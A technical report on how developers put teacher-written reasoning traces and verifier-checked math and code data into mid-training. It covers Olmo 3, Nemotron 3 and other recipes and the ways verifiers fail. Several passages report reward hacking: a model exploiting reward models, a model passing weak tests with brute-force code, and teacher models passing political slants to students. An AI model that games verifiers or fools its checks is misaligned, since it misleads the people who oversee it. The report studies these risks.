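# Distilled reasoning traces and verifier-filtered math and code data in mid-training

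## Mid-training, teachers and verifiers: the background

Mid-training is a stage in training a large language model that comes between general pretraining on web-scale text and the later stages that turn the model into an assistant. It uses a smaller, more carefully chosen body of text than pretraining does. According to *OctoThinker* (2025), a study of how mid-training prepares models for reinforcement learning, the term reportedly first appeared in an OpenAI job description in mid-2024.

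Since 2025, mid-training data has often included reasoning traces, the long step-by-step solutions that a language model writes before its final answer. The traces usually come from a different model than the one being trained. For many of them, a program has checked the final answer against a known result, and the new model then trains on the whole solution, including the reasoning. This is a fairly efficient way to teach a model mathematics and programming, but it is unclear what else the model learns from the traces.

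### The stages in order

Few developers publish their whole training recipe. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) give one of the fullest accounts in *Olmo 3*, which describes a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI. They also release the data and the checkpoints (saved versions of the weights) for every stage of training.

Pretraining starts from random weights and adjusts them so that the model assigns a higher probability to each next token, given the ones before it. Tokens are words or pieces of words. Olmo 3 was pretrained on up to 5.9 trillion of them, mostly from web pages, with code and academic PDFs added. The result is a base model, which continues text but does not reliably answer questions. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) gives the base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B an unfinished sentence about the president of the United States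 in 2006. The model completed the sentence with George W. Bush, then continued with text about executive orders, gambling law and plant breeders' rights.

*A Survey on LLM Mid-Training* (Tu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) defines mid-training chiefly as continuing pretraining's next-token prediction on a curated mix of data that strengthens particular skills while preserving general ones. For Olmo 3, this stage used 100 billion tokens, less than 2 percent of the pretraining total. The data included mathematics, code, question-and-answer pairs, instructions and reasoning traces, along with the best of the web pages, which the team kept so that the data would not shift too far from what the model had seen before. The learning rate, which sets how far each batch of text can move the weights, falls during this stage. For the 32-billion-parameter model, mid-training took about a day and a half of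 the roughly 47 days spent on the base model.

The next stage in this recipe is long-context extension, which raised Olmo 3's maximum sequence length from 8,192 tokens to 65,536. The team adjusted how the model encodes token positions and trained it on another 50 or 100 billion tokens, depending on model size, still with next-token prediction. About a third of the data was long documents, mostly scientific papers. The rest came from the mid-training mix, so this stage repeated much of that material.

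Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) then trains the model on pairs of prompts and responses. The reasoning version of Olmo 3 used nearly 2.3 million pairs. Many of the responses contain traces from QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from Alibaba's Qwen team, or from DeepSeek-R1. Lambert describes SFT as a per-token update, in which the model learns to predict the next token when the preceding text resembles its examples. For this report's purposes, the objective is therefore still next-token prediction. Olmo 3 then goes through preference tuning, in which the model learns from pairs of better and worse responses to the same prompt.

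Only the last stage, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), works on a different principle. Its data consists of problems without worked solutions. Olmo 3 used about 105,000 such prompts, most of them with some automatic test of success. The model writes its own attempts, a verifier scores them, and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely.

Other developers order these stages differently. Ettinger and colleagues note that context extension came before mid-training for Llama 3.1, after mid-training for Qwen 2.5 and Qwen 3, and after SFT for GLM 4.5. *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) treats context extension as one of the purposes of mid-training rather than as a separate stage.

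The boundary between pretraining and mid-training is no clearer. *Mid-Training of Large Language Models* (Mo, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes a second stage of Qwen3's pretraining that ran for 5 trillion tokens with extra science, code, reasoning and synthetic data. Olmo 3 added largely the same kinds of data in a stage called mid-training, but with one-fiftieth as many tokens. According to the same survey, DeepSeek-V3 has no separate stage of this kind between general pretraining and context extension. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) notes that the term has no standard definition and applies it to any phase between pretraining and post-training whose dataset is smaller than the pretraining set and larger than the post-training set. *Reinforcement Mid-Training* (2025) proposes moving reinforcement learning into this stage, which would change the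 training objective as well. Claims about "mid-training" are therefore hard to interpret without knowing what text was used, how much of it, and what training came before and after.

### One problem, one trace, one check

Suppose a developer has this word problem, with its answer on file. A shop has 15 boxes of 12 eggs. It sells 9 full boxes and then 7 single eggs. How many eggs remain? A strong model receives the problem and writes:

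1. The question is about eggs, so I should convert the boxes into eggs.
2. 15 boxes hold 15 × 12 = 180 eggs.
3. 9 boxes hold 9 × 12 = 98 eggs.
4. That leaves 180 − 98 = 82 eggs.
5. Wait, 9 × 12 is 108.
6. So 180 − 108 = 72 eggs remain.
7. The shop also sells 7 single eggs.
8. 72 − 7 = 65.
9. Textbook answers are usually whole numbers and this is one, so there is no need to check it.
10. Final answer, in a box: 65.

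The strong model is the teacher, the model whose outputs become training data. The student is the model that will train on the ten lines. A teacher is external if another organisation made it and internal if the student's developer did. The ten lines are the reasoning trace, which many writers call a "chain of thought". The box is a formatting convention that lets a program find the answer without interpreting the rest.

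That program is the verifier. It extracts 65, finds the same number in the key and accepts the trace. In Olmo 3's reinforcement learning, the mathematics verifier normalises the answer, compares it with the reference using SymPy, a library for symbolic algebra, and returns 1 or 0. For code, the verifier runs the program against test cases. A verifier can also be a language model acting as a judge, which is how Olmo 3 scored general chat.

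Answer-only filtering keeps or drops a trace based only on whether its final answer is correct. *Reinforcement Learning Teachers of Test Time Scaling* (Cetin, Zhao and Tang, 2025) describes this as the normal way to build a dataset of reasoning traces. A reasoning model answers problems with known solutions, and the developer filters its traces by comparing them with those solutions. Often another model then tidies up the grammar and layout. Drawing several traces per problem and keeping the ones that the verifier accepts is called rejection sampling.

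The egg trace passes because its answer is right, and the slip in line 3 and the bad advice in line 9 pass with it. A developer might well want to keep the slip, since lines 3 to 5 show a model catching its own mistake, but has no such reason to keep line 9. The verifier can't distinguish the two. Real traces can contain far more errors that the verifier doesn't catch, because they are much longer. During Olmo 3's reinforcement learning, the reasoning models' attempts averaged more than 10,000 tokens.

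### Imitation and reward

In mid-training the accepted trace becomes ordinary text, and the student's weights θ change so as to reduce the next-token loss:

L(θ) = −Σₜ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁; θ)

Here xₜ is the token at position t, and p is the probability that the student assigned to it given the earlier text. The sum runs over every token, so line 9 is counted in the same way as line 8. No term measures whether the answer was correct. The verifier affected only whether the trace was included in the dataset.

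The loss is also largest on the tokens to which the student assigned the lowest probability. A token with a probability of one half adds about 0.7 to the loss, and one with a probability of one in a hundred adds about 4.6. Unusual phrasing in the teacher's text therefore changes the weights more, per token, than phrasing the student would have produced anyway.

Ettinger and colleagues found that a model can pick up an incidental feature of its mid-training data that nobody meant to teach. They compared versions of an instruction dataset in microanneals, short trial runs that measure what one dataset adds before it can enter the mid-training mix. Models trained on a version with special tokens separating the turns in a chat kept producing those tokens in their own output, and the score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 49.43 to 0. The team attributes most of the drop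 to the scoring program, which could no longer find the answers. A version with the same chat layout in ordinary text scored 46.02, so the problem came from the special tokens, which the model had never seen in pretraining. This example concerns formatting and is not evidence about values or character.

Reinforcement learning works from a different quantity. For a problem x, the model samples an attempt y, the verifier returns a reward r, and training raises the average:

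J(θ) = E[r(x, y)]

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the report in which the Chinese company DeepSeek-AI presented its reasoning model, describes the reward used for its first version as resting solely on the correctness of the final answer, with no constraint on the reasoning. (The same report also lists a format reward, added with equal weight, for putting the reasoning between the right tags.)

Reinforcement learning also affects the steps that the verifier doesn't check. Olmo 3's method samples a group of attempts per problem and gives each one its reward minus the group's average. If four attempts out of sixteen are correct, the average is 0.25, so every token in a correct attempt receives +0.75 and every token in a wrong one receives −0.25, whether or not the step it belongs to is sound. Unlike in imitation, the text is the model's own, so it doesn't bring in another model's habits. The effects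 of a habit that appears at the same rate in right and wrong attempts also cancel on average. The next-token loss has no such cancellation, so the student moves towards any habit that is common in the accepted traces, even if it didn't help produce the answer. In reinforcement learning, cancellation fails for habits that make acceptance more likely, including ways of fooling the verifier. DeepSeek-AI avoided neural reward models for reasoning tasks because it had seen that models learn to exploit them in long training runs.

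Imitation has a large practical advantage over reinforcement learning when a model can't yet solve a problem. In reinforcement learning, if all sixteen attempts are wrong, each receives zero reward and the model learns nothing from the problem (Olmo 3's training discards such groups). Cetin and colleagues stress that reinforcement learning needs a model that already succeeds occasionally, whereas a worked solution gives the model the right answer in every update. They also cite an argument that a trace's structure may matter even more to a weak student than its correctness. This would fit with imitation's loss, which doesn't measure correctness.

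### How the practice arose

Models were trained on machine-written solutions with checked answers before long reasoning traces came into use. Tu and colleagues describe MathGenie, a 2024 pipeline that altered existing solutions, worked backwards from them to new problems, and then generated verified answers. Synthetic maths data was also used in mid-training by then. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (January 2025) presented the previous generation of Olmo, which had a specialised data mix for the end of base training. The domain-specific part of that mix was mostly synthetic.

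DeepSeek-R1, from the same month, changed the scale and the kind of text. DeepSeek-AI first applied reinforcement learning directly to a base model, without fine-tuning it on examples. The model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent over the run, and its responses grew longer and began to include checking and backtracking. The responses were also hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese, problems that a reward for correct answers does not prevent. The company therefore built a longer pipeline for the released model. *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025) reports that the company used an intermediate checkpoint from the same project as the teacher, drew about 600,000 reasoning samples from it by rejection sampling, keeping only correct responses, and added about 200,000 samples on other subjects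 for a round of SFT.

DeepSeek-AI then used the same 800,000 samples to train Qwen and Llama models of 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, according to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), which reconstructs the project step by step. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) reports that this worked better for smaller models than repeating the reinforcement learning. The released models also gave other groups a teacher they could run themselves. Public collections of traces followed, and developers at first used them in SFT, as DeepSeek-AI had for R1.

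Within the year, reasoning traces had moved earlier in the pipeline, and base models were being trained on teachers' traces before any instruction tuning or reinforcement learning. In October 2025, Mo and colleagues already called reasoning data in mid-training a trend. Two months later, Olmo 3 included filtered or rewritten versions of several public trace collections in its mid-training mix. The stated aim was to prepare the model for post-training, and Olmo 3 used traces again in SFT.

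The February 2025 analysis of R1 suggested, almost in passing, that future research could look at what distillation does to a model's "values and personality". That remark leads to two questions. The first is who decides which model checkpoint writes the traces, and who decides which program accepts them. The second concerns steps like line 9 of the egg problem. If the student imitates the whole trace and the verifier checks only the boxed answer, which of the teacher's other tendencies can reach the student, whether by accident or because someone put them there?

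## What developers report putting into the mix

How much a teacher model can pass on to a student depends partly on how much of the student's training text the teacher generated. Outsiders can rarely find this out, but for Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues list every source in the 100-billion-token mid-training mix, with sizes.

### Olmo 3, source by source

Nine of the sources are reasoning traces, which the team calls "thinking" data. OMR in the table stands for OpenMathReasoning, an Nvidia dataset.

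| Source | Tokens in the mix | Teacher |
|---|---|---|
| QwQ Reasoning Traces | 1.87 billion | QwQ |
| General Reasoning Mix | 1.87 billion | Not named |
| Llama Nemotron Reasoning Traces | 1.25 billion | Not named |
| OpenThoughts2 Reasoning Traces | 1.25 billion | Not named |
| OMR Rewrite FullThoughts | 850 million | Original writer not named; GPT-4.1 edited the text |
| Code Meta-Reasoning | 459 million | GPT-4.1 and o4-mini |
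| Math Meta-Reasoning | 381 million | GPT-4.1 and o4-mini |
| Gemini Reasoning Traces | 246 million | A Gemini model |
| Program-Verifiable | 159 million | GPT-4.1 and o4-mini |

Together these come to about 8.3 billion tokens, or 8.3 percent of the mix. The team made the two meta-reasoning sets and the program-verifiable set itself, using OpenAI models as teachers. These three sets hold 1 billion tokens, and the other 7.3 billion come from collections that other groups had already published.

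Just over half of the trace tokens come from the General Reasoning Mix, Llama Nemotron and OpenThoughts2. The appendix on mid-training data lists the subjects these datasets cover and gives a reference for each, but does not name the teacher model. The General Reasoning Mix combines three earlier datasets. So even when anyone can download a model's training data, identifying the teacher behind a given trace can mean going back through one or two other publications.

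Unlike ordinary worked solutions, the traces in the meta-reasoning sets were written for particular exercises, such as estimating a problem's difficulty, working backwards from the answer or recovering from an error. First, o4-mini received a problem with its correct answer and annotated it with common pitfalls, among other things. GPT-4.1 and o4-mini then wrote the traces, using the pitfalls for the error exercises. The teacher may therefore have been asked to write a slip and recovery like the one in lines 3 to 5 of the egg trace.

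### How much of it a program checked

Of the nine sets, the program-verifiable set is the only one for which Ettinger and colleagues clearly describe filtering by answer, using Python programs to test the teacher models' outputs. The team used 159 million of the 438 million tokens available in this set, which makes up 0.16 percent of the mix.

The appendix gives a single list of filters for most of the reused collections. The team kept only permissively licensed text. It removed empty, truncated and heavily repetitive responses, a model's overt references to itself, and traces with more than 5 percent Chinese characters. It also ran checks of "verifiable claims and safety". The appendix does not describe what these checks involved or list which collections had already passed an answer check before the Allen Institute took them.

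If all of them had, including the original OpenMathReasoning solutions, checked traces would still make up only about 7.5 percent of the mix. The true share lies somewhere between that and 0.16 percent, so it would be wrong to call the mix as a whole verified. For the OpenMathReasoning rewrite, any earlier check also applied to a different text, since GPT-4.1 edited the solutions afterwards. (Its instructions were to improve clarity, flow and formatting and to preserve all the reasoning.)

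### The rest of the machine-written text

Traces are a fairly small part of the model-generated text in this mix. Synthetic mathematics contributes about 19 billion tokens, rewritten Python 10 billion, question-and-answer data about 14 billion, and instruction data about 6 billion. Including the traces, the sources the team labels synthetic make up 57.5 percent of the total. Some of this synthetic data comes from templates filled with benchmark questions rather than from a language model.

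The shares were a compromise, because in trial runs of 100 billion tokens each, a mix with more mathematics, code and traces did better on mathematics and code but worse on general questions.

For mathematics, the team considered 25 sources and kept five. The largest, at 10.7 billion tokens, came from OLMo 2. Another 7.4 billion tokens are mathematical web pages that Qwen3 rewrote. The remaining 1.1 billion, called TinyMATH, started from the 7,500 training problems of MATH, a mathematics benchmark. The team generated 100 similar problems for each, then Python programs that solve them and conversations about the solutions. The team describes no answer check for TinyMATH, and a rewritten web page usually has no single answer to check.

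The team checked the Python data before a model rewrote it. They discarded source files with syntax errors and filtered the rest with a linter, a program that flags poor style and likely bugs. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct then rewrote the remaining files, once for style and once to optimise the code.

The team wanted to use SwallowMath, a dataset of math web pages that a Llama model had rewritten, but would have had to put "Llama" in the name of any model trained on it. So it ran the same prompt on the same web collection with Qwen3. The new version was longer, which the team suggests is because Qwen3 is "chattier" than Llama. The comparison shows that a teacher's style can carry into the data even when the prompt and source material are fixed, but not that a student trained on the data becomes chattier too.

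The team also searched the mid-training data for overlap with the benchmarks it would use to test the model. Many of the matches were in existing datasets such as Flan, an instruction collection, and some datasets contained complete validation or test sets. Removing the overlap keeps it from inflating benchmark scores but doesn't check whether the solutions in the data are correct.

The long-context stage takes about 66 percent of its data from the mid-training mix. If the team sampled the mix evenly, this stage adds another 2.8 billion tokens of traces for the 7-billion-parameter model and 5.5 billion for the 32-billion-parameter model.

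*Olmo Hybrid* (Merrill, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a second model trained on the traces. It has 7 billion parameters and a different architecture from Olmo 3, but was trained on Olmo 3's mid-training and long-context data. If both models showed the same odd behavior, this would therefore not count as two independent observations. The pair might still be useful for studying such behavior, since the models share most of their training data but differ in architecture.

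### Nvidia puts traces into pretraining

Nvidia describes its data for the Nemotron 3 models in similar detail, but has no stage called mid-training. It trained both Nano and Super on 25 trillion tokens in two phases, shifting towards high-quality sources in the second. In *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), the second phase covers the last 1.5 trillion tokens. In *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), it covers the last 5 trillion and coincides with the fall in the learning rate. Apart from its name, Super's second phase therefore resembles mid-training, though it is fifty times as long as Olmo 3's. Both models then had a long-context stage that took about 80 percent of its data from the second phase's mix.

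Pretraining for both models included what Nvidia calls SFT-style data, meaning prompts with responses in mathematics, code and science. DeepSeek-R1 generated some of the responses. Nvidia also built a large set of scientific reasoning questions for Nano. It gave passages from scientific web documents to Qwen3-235B-A22B-Thinking-2507, a reasoning model from Alibaba, and had it write a graduate-level question inspired by each. The model then answered each question without seeing the passage.

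The result was 4.3 million examples with 31.7 billion tokens. That is almost four times as many tokens as in all of Olmo 3's traces, but little more than 0.1 percent of Nano's pretraining total. Nvidia reports filtering the traces to remove "model-specific idiosyncrasies" but does not specify which. The model had invented the questions, so there was no independent answer key, and Nvidia describes no check of the answers.

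Reasoning is a small share of the text that Qwen models generated for Nvidia. To get more high-quality English text, Nvidia used Qwen3-30B-A3B to rephrase web pages, which produced 2.1 trillion tokens, and to translate pages from nine languages into English. After Nano's training had begun, Nvidia found that its quality classifiers had given high scores to some uninformative translations, such as advertisements and everyday conversations. It ran another filter before publishing the dataset and removed about 10.6 percent of the tokens. The public version is therefore somewhat cleaner than the text Nano was trained on, which matters to anyone searching it for the source of a trait in Nano.

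Nvidia's checks on synthetic code and questions vary widely in what they can detect. For Nano, Nvidia had Qwen3 32B rewrite its Python files, then tested the results for syntax errors and ran a linter on them. Olmo 3 checks before rewriting, but checking afterward at least covers the text the student trains on.

For Super, the smaller of OpenAI's two open-weight GPT-OSS models wrote about 14 million Python problems and the larger one wrote solutions. Nvidia discarded solutions that imported extra libraries or didn't parse as Python, which left 15 million of about 23 million problem-solution pairs. Parsing checks only syntax, so a function that returns the wrong number can still pass.

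Language models checked other parts of Super's data. GPT-OSS 120B scored solutions to a small set of algorithm problems and corrected those it judged wrong. Qwen3-235B-A22B-Thinking-2507 both generated and evaluated a set of formal logic problems. For 3.5 million multiple-choice questions, Qwen3-235B-A22B wrote the questions and DeepSeek-V3 answered each one several times. Nvidia kept the samples that agreed with the majority answer. This removes occasional errors but keeps those that DeepSeek-V3 makes most of the time.

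Nvidia's internal audits of synthetic data found that some teacher models occasionally generated reasoning traces and answers that promoted nationalistic narratives or aligned with particular political entities. Nvidia says it removed these from Nano's SFT data using keyword patterns, including phrases such as "our values". It mentions no equivalent filter for the pretraining data, although DeepSeek and Qwen models generated text for both stages.

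### How far other recipes differ

Developers disagree widely about how much of mid-training should consist of traces. *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* (2026) describes 1.2 trillion tokens of mid-training, followed by SFT. Long traces made up 86.1 percent of the mix in one of these stages and 75.0 percent in the other, and the higher figure appears to belong to mid-training. Even at 75 percent, mid-training would include about 900 billion tokens of long traces, more than a hundred times the amount in Olmo 3. The paper gives proportions by category and doesn't name the individual datasets.

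They also report that many traces are too long for the sequences used in pretraining. Traces from strong teachers often exceed 10,000 tokens, and some run past 30,000, but ZAYA1 was pretrained on sequences of only about 4,000 tokens, compared with about 32,000 in mid-training. Olmo 3 has a similar mismatch in mid-training, where the maximum sequence length was 8,192 tokens but traces in the QwQ collection in its data pool average nearly 11,000. Even so, the ZAYA1 developers gave reasoning data more weight in the second phase of pretraining, which used the same short sequences. They cite work suggesting that long traces in pretraining and mid-training can bring gains that later fine-tuning doesn't recover.

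*Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a much smaller stage of about 60 billion tokens. About 40 percent of the tokens were reasoning data, 30 percent code and agent data, and 30 percent general chat. The developers put the chain of thought between special tokens, whereas the Olmo 3 team kept special chat tokens out of mid-training.

The mid-training mix in *EngGPT2* (2026) consists of public post-training and reasoning datasets. For a model like this, mid-training data differs from SFT data mainly in when it is used.

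*JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026) describes data checking more clearly than most papers do. The developers had DeepSeek V3.2 write full solutions to science and engineering problems and kept only those that matched a known answer or won a majority vote. They also turned scientific papers into graduate-level questions, following Nvidia's method, and generated several independent lines of reasoning for each. The paper mentions filtering by known answers and votes only for the first set. Synthetic data of all kinds made up more than 60 percent of mid-training tokens.

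According to *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Beam's first mid-training stage used 90 percent new data and 10 percent high-quality text kept from pretraining. The developers used many different open models to clean and rewrite the sources, solve tasks and judge the results, so that no single model's idiosyncrasies would dominate the data.

Using several teacher models probably dilutes the habits of any one of them, but it would do little against habits that most of them share. The checking has a similar limit. Where a task had no known answer, one of the models supplied it, so a verifier that compares later answers with that one measures agreement between models rather than correctness.

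Most of these mixes contain solutions to self-contained problems. *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026) instead uses agent traces, in which a model's actions alternate with the output of its tools, such as test logs or file contents. In its runs of 100 billion tokens, the tool output stayed in the student's context, but only the turns written by the teacher model counted towards the loss. When the researchers included the tool output in the loss as well, the score after identical SFT was about 10 points lower on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of software repair tasks. They suggest that predicting long, noisy output takes capacity away from learning the agent's actions.

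### A model without outside teachers

Microsoft AI (2026), by contrast, states that it trained its reasoning model MAI-Thinking-1 from scratch, without distillation from third-party models. According to the DeepLearning.AI article *Microsoft strikes out on its own*, the company used 30 trillion tokens for pretraining and 3.55 trillion for mid-training, most of them human-generated. Huang, in the newsletter *Agentic AI*, writes that reinforcement learning started from a checkpoint that had not been trained on any reasoning traces. Microsoft reports that the finished model scored 97.0 percent on the 2025 AIME, so strong results in mathematics evidently do not require traces from an outside teacher.

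Microsoft avoided external teachers but still used its own models as teachers. Bouchard notes in *What Did Microsoft's MAI Model Actually Train On?* that the company used self-distillation and synthetic environments later, during reinforcement learning. The DeepLearning.AI article describes Microsoft fine-tuning separate copies of its model into specialists and using them to teach a single student. Microsoft hasn't published the full list of its datasets and suppliers. Huang reports that the company tried to remove machine-written text from its web crawl, but outsiders can't tell how well this worked.

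### The reported data side by side

The table compares individual datasets where possible, because a single developer often uses several teachers and several kinds of check.

| Model and data | Stage | Tokens | Teacher | Check applied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3, program-verifiable problems | Mid-training | 159 million | GPT-4.1, o4-mini | Python programs test the answers |
| Olmo 3, reused trace collections | Mid-training | 7.3 billion | QwQ, Gemini and others not named | Quality filters; extent of answer checks unclear |
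| Nemotron 3 Nano, scientific reasoning | Pretraining | 31.7 billion | Qwen3-235B-A22B-Thinking-2507 | No answer check described |
| Nemotron 3 Super, Python problems | Pretraining | 15 million pairs (tokens not given) | GPT-OSS 20B and 120B | No extra imports; code must parse |
| Nemotron 3 Super, multiple choice | Pretraining | 1.6 billion | Qwen3-235B-A22B, DeepSeek-V3 | Majority vote |
| JoyAI-LLM Flash, science problems | Mid-training | Part of a synthetic share above 60% | DeepSeek V3.2 | Known answer or majority vote |
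| Beam, new data | First mid-training stage | 90% of the mix | Many open models | Known or model-written answers; models judge quality |
| MAI-Thinking-1, whole stage | Mid-training | 3.55 trillion | No third-party teacher | Not applicable |

The teachers in the table are less varied than the models trained on their output. Nearly every named teacher comes from Alibaba's Qwen family, DeepSeek or OpenAI. A tendency shared by the teachers in one of these groups could therefore spread to models at several companies, even though each company assembled its own mix.

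OpenAI and Google appear in these recipes only as the makers of teacher models for other developers' students. The recipes do not show what OpenAI, Google or Anthropic put into their own mid-training, including whether they use traces, how many, which checkpoint generates them and what check the traces must pass. The other developers' practices vary too much to support a guess, with shares of traces ranging from apparently none in MAI-Thinking-1 to at least three-quarters in ZAYA1.

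## How traces are generated and checked

Developers disagree about how many traces to use, but they produce them in much the same way. In outline:

```
for each problem:
    get an answer key, a set of tests or a checking program
    repeat n times:
        trace = the teacher's full response
        if trace is cut off or repetitive: drop it
        answer = final answer or code found in trace
        if there is no answer, or the verifier rejects it: drop trace
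        rewrite trace (optional)
        if problem or trace overlaps a benchmark: drop it
        format problem and trace as text and add to the dataset
```

Some developers skip steps or change the order.

### From a problem to a training document

Ettinger and colleagues used a script to generate the problems in Olmo 3's program-verifiable set. Suppose, to use an invented example, that the script produces the problem of writing 98 as the sum of two prime numbers. The Python checker tests whether both numbers are prime and add up to 98. It accepts both 19 + 79 and 37 + 61, so nobody has to store an answer key. Changing 98 to another number gives a new problem.

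The GPT-4.1 and o4-mini traces that passed the check formed a pool of about 384,000 documents, and 158,000 of these went into the mix. They average roughly 1,000 tokens, about a tenth of the length of the QwQ traces. In a microanneal of 5 billion tokens, 250 million tokens of this data added 1 to 2 points on mathematics and coding tasks, compared with a run on other mathematics and code. This comparison measures the combined effect of the problems, the traces and the check. Measuring the effect of the check alone would require another run that includes the rejected traces.

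Many developers instead start from problems that other people wrote, and the choice of source can matter a great deal. In *OpenThoughts*, Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025) ran more than 1,000 experiments on the steps of this pipeline. For each version of a step, they made 31,600 examples, fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on them and averaged its scores on eight mathematics, coding and science benchmarks. Among 27 sources of coding questions, the best gave an average of 38.8 and the worst gave 21.6. Variety among the sources didn't help. Questions from the two best sources gave an average of 41.3, while the same number of questions spread over 16 sources gave 36.4.

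They also varied the number of traces per question while holding dataset size fixed. For mathematics, with exact duplicates removed, one trace per question scored 41.7 and sixteen scored 40.1. For science, one trace scored 35.0 and sixteen scored 36.2. They chose sixteen mainly because it yields far more data from the same questions.

A trace breaks off when the teacher reaches its token limit. Such traces have no final answer, but dropping them probably removes more traces for hard problems, which tend to need longer ones. Guha and colleagues saw a similar problem when they tested finished models. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest average of the models they accessed through an API, but the lowest score of all on JEEBench, a set of problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. On some problems it had used up its token budget while thinking and returned nothing.

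#### Editing after the check

OpenMathReasoning takes its questions from public forums. Any check on its original traces was done before GPT-4.1 rewrote them. Ettinger and colleagues tried nine ways of rewriting the solutions and kept the one that did best in trials. Training on the full rewritten dataset, with an equal amount of web text, raised MATH scores by 5.5 points and GSM8K scores by 8.4.

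Running the verifier again could catch a final answer that GPT-4.1 changed by mistake, but the team does not describe a second run. A second run would still miss edits that leave the final answer unchanged, such as an altered intermediate step, a deleted expression of doubt or an added remark. The student also learns to imitate both GPT-4.1 and the model that wrote the original trace, so anyone who later traces an odd habit to this data has to consider both models as possible sources.

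The Python data raises the same issue, since Qwen2.5-Coder's style and optimisation passes came after the syntax and linter checks. In trial runs, models trained on the output of the style pass alone scored 41.75 on CruxEval and 36.76 on MBPP, two coding benchmarks. Those trained on the full dataset scored 35.92 and 31.72, though they did slightly better on a third benchmark, HumanEval. Some of the optimised code may no longer work, which is one of several possible reasons it could be worse training data, and the team doesn't mention running it.

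#### Overlap and format

To remove benchmark questions, Ettinger and colleagues built a tool that samples short word sequences from each document at regular intervals and looks them up in an index of benchmark text. When a sequence matches, the tool checks the neighbouring sequences and removes the document if enough of them also match. An early version missed the reading-comprehension benchmark SQuAD v2 because of a preprocessing fault. Some scores were lower with the cleaned data, but the score on GSM8K, which had leaked in full, was higher. Ettinger and colleagues cite another group that found a similar result and attributed it to the leaked questions being in a different format from the test.

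Formatting comes last. Olmo 3's instruction data uses blank lines between conversation turns instead of the special tokens discussed earlier, which had disrupted the model's output.

### How verifiers go wrong

A verifier can accept a wrong answer (a false accept) or reject a right one (a false reject). Error rates for the checks on mid-training data are hard to find, and Ettinger and colleagues give none for their Python checkers. Most of the evidence below comes from fine-tuning data or from benchmark scoring, which uses the same kinds of programs.

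#### Matching against a key

In mathematics, a plain string comparison rejects "0.5" when the answer key has "1/2". Symbolic algebra prevents this kind of error, but a correct answer can still fail if it has an unexpected unit or appears in an unexpected place. Ettinger and colleagues found that short-answer benchmarks counted some correct responses as wrong because the lists of acceptable answers used for scoring were often incomplete, so they converted several of these benchmarks to multiple choice.

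A checking program like the one for the prime-number problem doesn't rely on the incomplete list, but it can have bugs. For example, if it treats 1 as a prime, it wrongly accepts 1 + 97.

Failing to find the answer in a model's output can cause much larger errors than comparing it incorrectly. Guha and colleagues tested Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning-plus, which scored 76.0 on the 2024 AIME but only 0.8 on LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of competitive programming problems. DeepSeek-R1 scored 76.0 and 75.2 on the same two tests. Guha and colleagues attribute the Microsoft model's low score to its often leaving out the marker that opens a Python code block, which the scoring program uses to find the code. A filter with the same rule would throw out nearly all of this model's programs, including the correct ones.

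#### Majority vote

In their filtering experiments on mathematics, Guha and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to take majority votes. They gave it the last 1,000 characters of each of sixteen solutions and asked it to pick out those that agreed with the majority. For code, they asked it to judge which programs would behave identically, without running them.

One of their side experiments allows a rough estimate of how many wrong answers a majority vote accepts. DeepSeek-R1 labelled 2,000 US Supreme Court opinions as conservative, liberal or neither, five times each, producing 10,000 traces. A majority vote kept 8,300 of them, while checking against legal experts' labels instead kept only 7,360. If both filters started from the same traces, the vote must have accepted at least 940 that the experts' labels would reject, which is at least 11 percent of the accepted traces and more than a third of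 all the wrong ones. This task requires legal judgement, so the rate for mathematics could be quite different, but a majority vote there also keeps any mistake that the teacher makes most of the time.

#### Unit tests

A language model often writes the test cases for code. *Training Olmo 3 to Think and Code*, a blog post by the contributor who led Olmo 3's post-training for code, describes one method. GPT-4.1 rewrote each problem more clearly and wrote a Python solution and a list of tests. The contributor then ran the tests on the solution and dropped the problem as unreliable if fewer than 80 percent passed. If more than 80 percent passed, the contributor kept the problem and deleted the failing tests, assuming they were faulty. This left 187,000 problems.

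The assumption will sometimes be wrong. Suppose GPT-4.1's solution crashes on an empty list, and only one of the ten tests covers that case. The rule deletes that test because the solution fails it, and a program with the same bug then passes the other nine. Correct programs can also fail, because if GPT-4.1 made the same mistake about the problem in both the solution and the tests, the solution passes the faulty tests and the rule keeps them.

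Tests can also be too easy. During reinforcement learning, the contributor noticed that the model was writing brute-force programs, which try every possibility and become very slow on large inputs. These programs passed GPT-4.1's tests, which used only short inputs, but ran out of time on LiveCodeBench. The contributor switched to tests from real programming competitions, some of them hundreds of megabytes in size. Neither this change nor training directly on the benchmark raised the LiveCodeBench score as far as the contributor wanted, so weak tests were not the only obstacle. Fine-tuning on traces from QwQ helped much more.

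Venkatkrishna, Paul and Gurevych (2026) needed reliable tests for *Aletheia*, a study of models that judge code. They started from a collection of competition problems with about 25 synthetic tests each, and kept a problem only if its tests accepted more than 90 percent of the correct user-submitted programs and rejected more than 90 percent of the incorrect ones. These thresholds are minimum standards for a careful selection, not average error rates, but they show what researchers currently regard as good tests.

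Even fairly accurate tests can let through a lot of wrong code on problems the teacher rarely solves. Suppose the tests reject 10 percent of correct programs and accept 10 percent of incorrect ones. If the teacher solves a problem in 20 of 100 attempts, the tests accept 18 correct programs and 8 incorrect ones, so 31 percent of the accepted programs are wrong. If the teacher solves it in 80 attempts, the tests accept 72 correct programs and 2 incorrect ones, so less than 3 percent are wrong.

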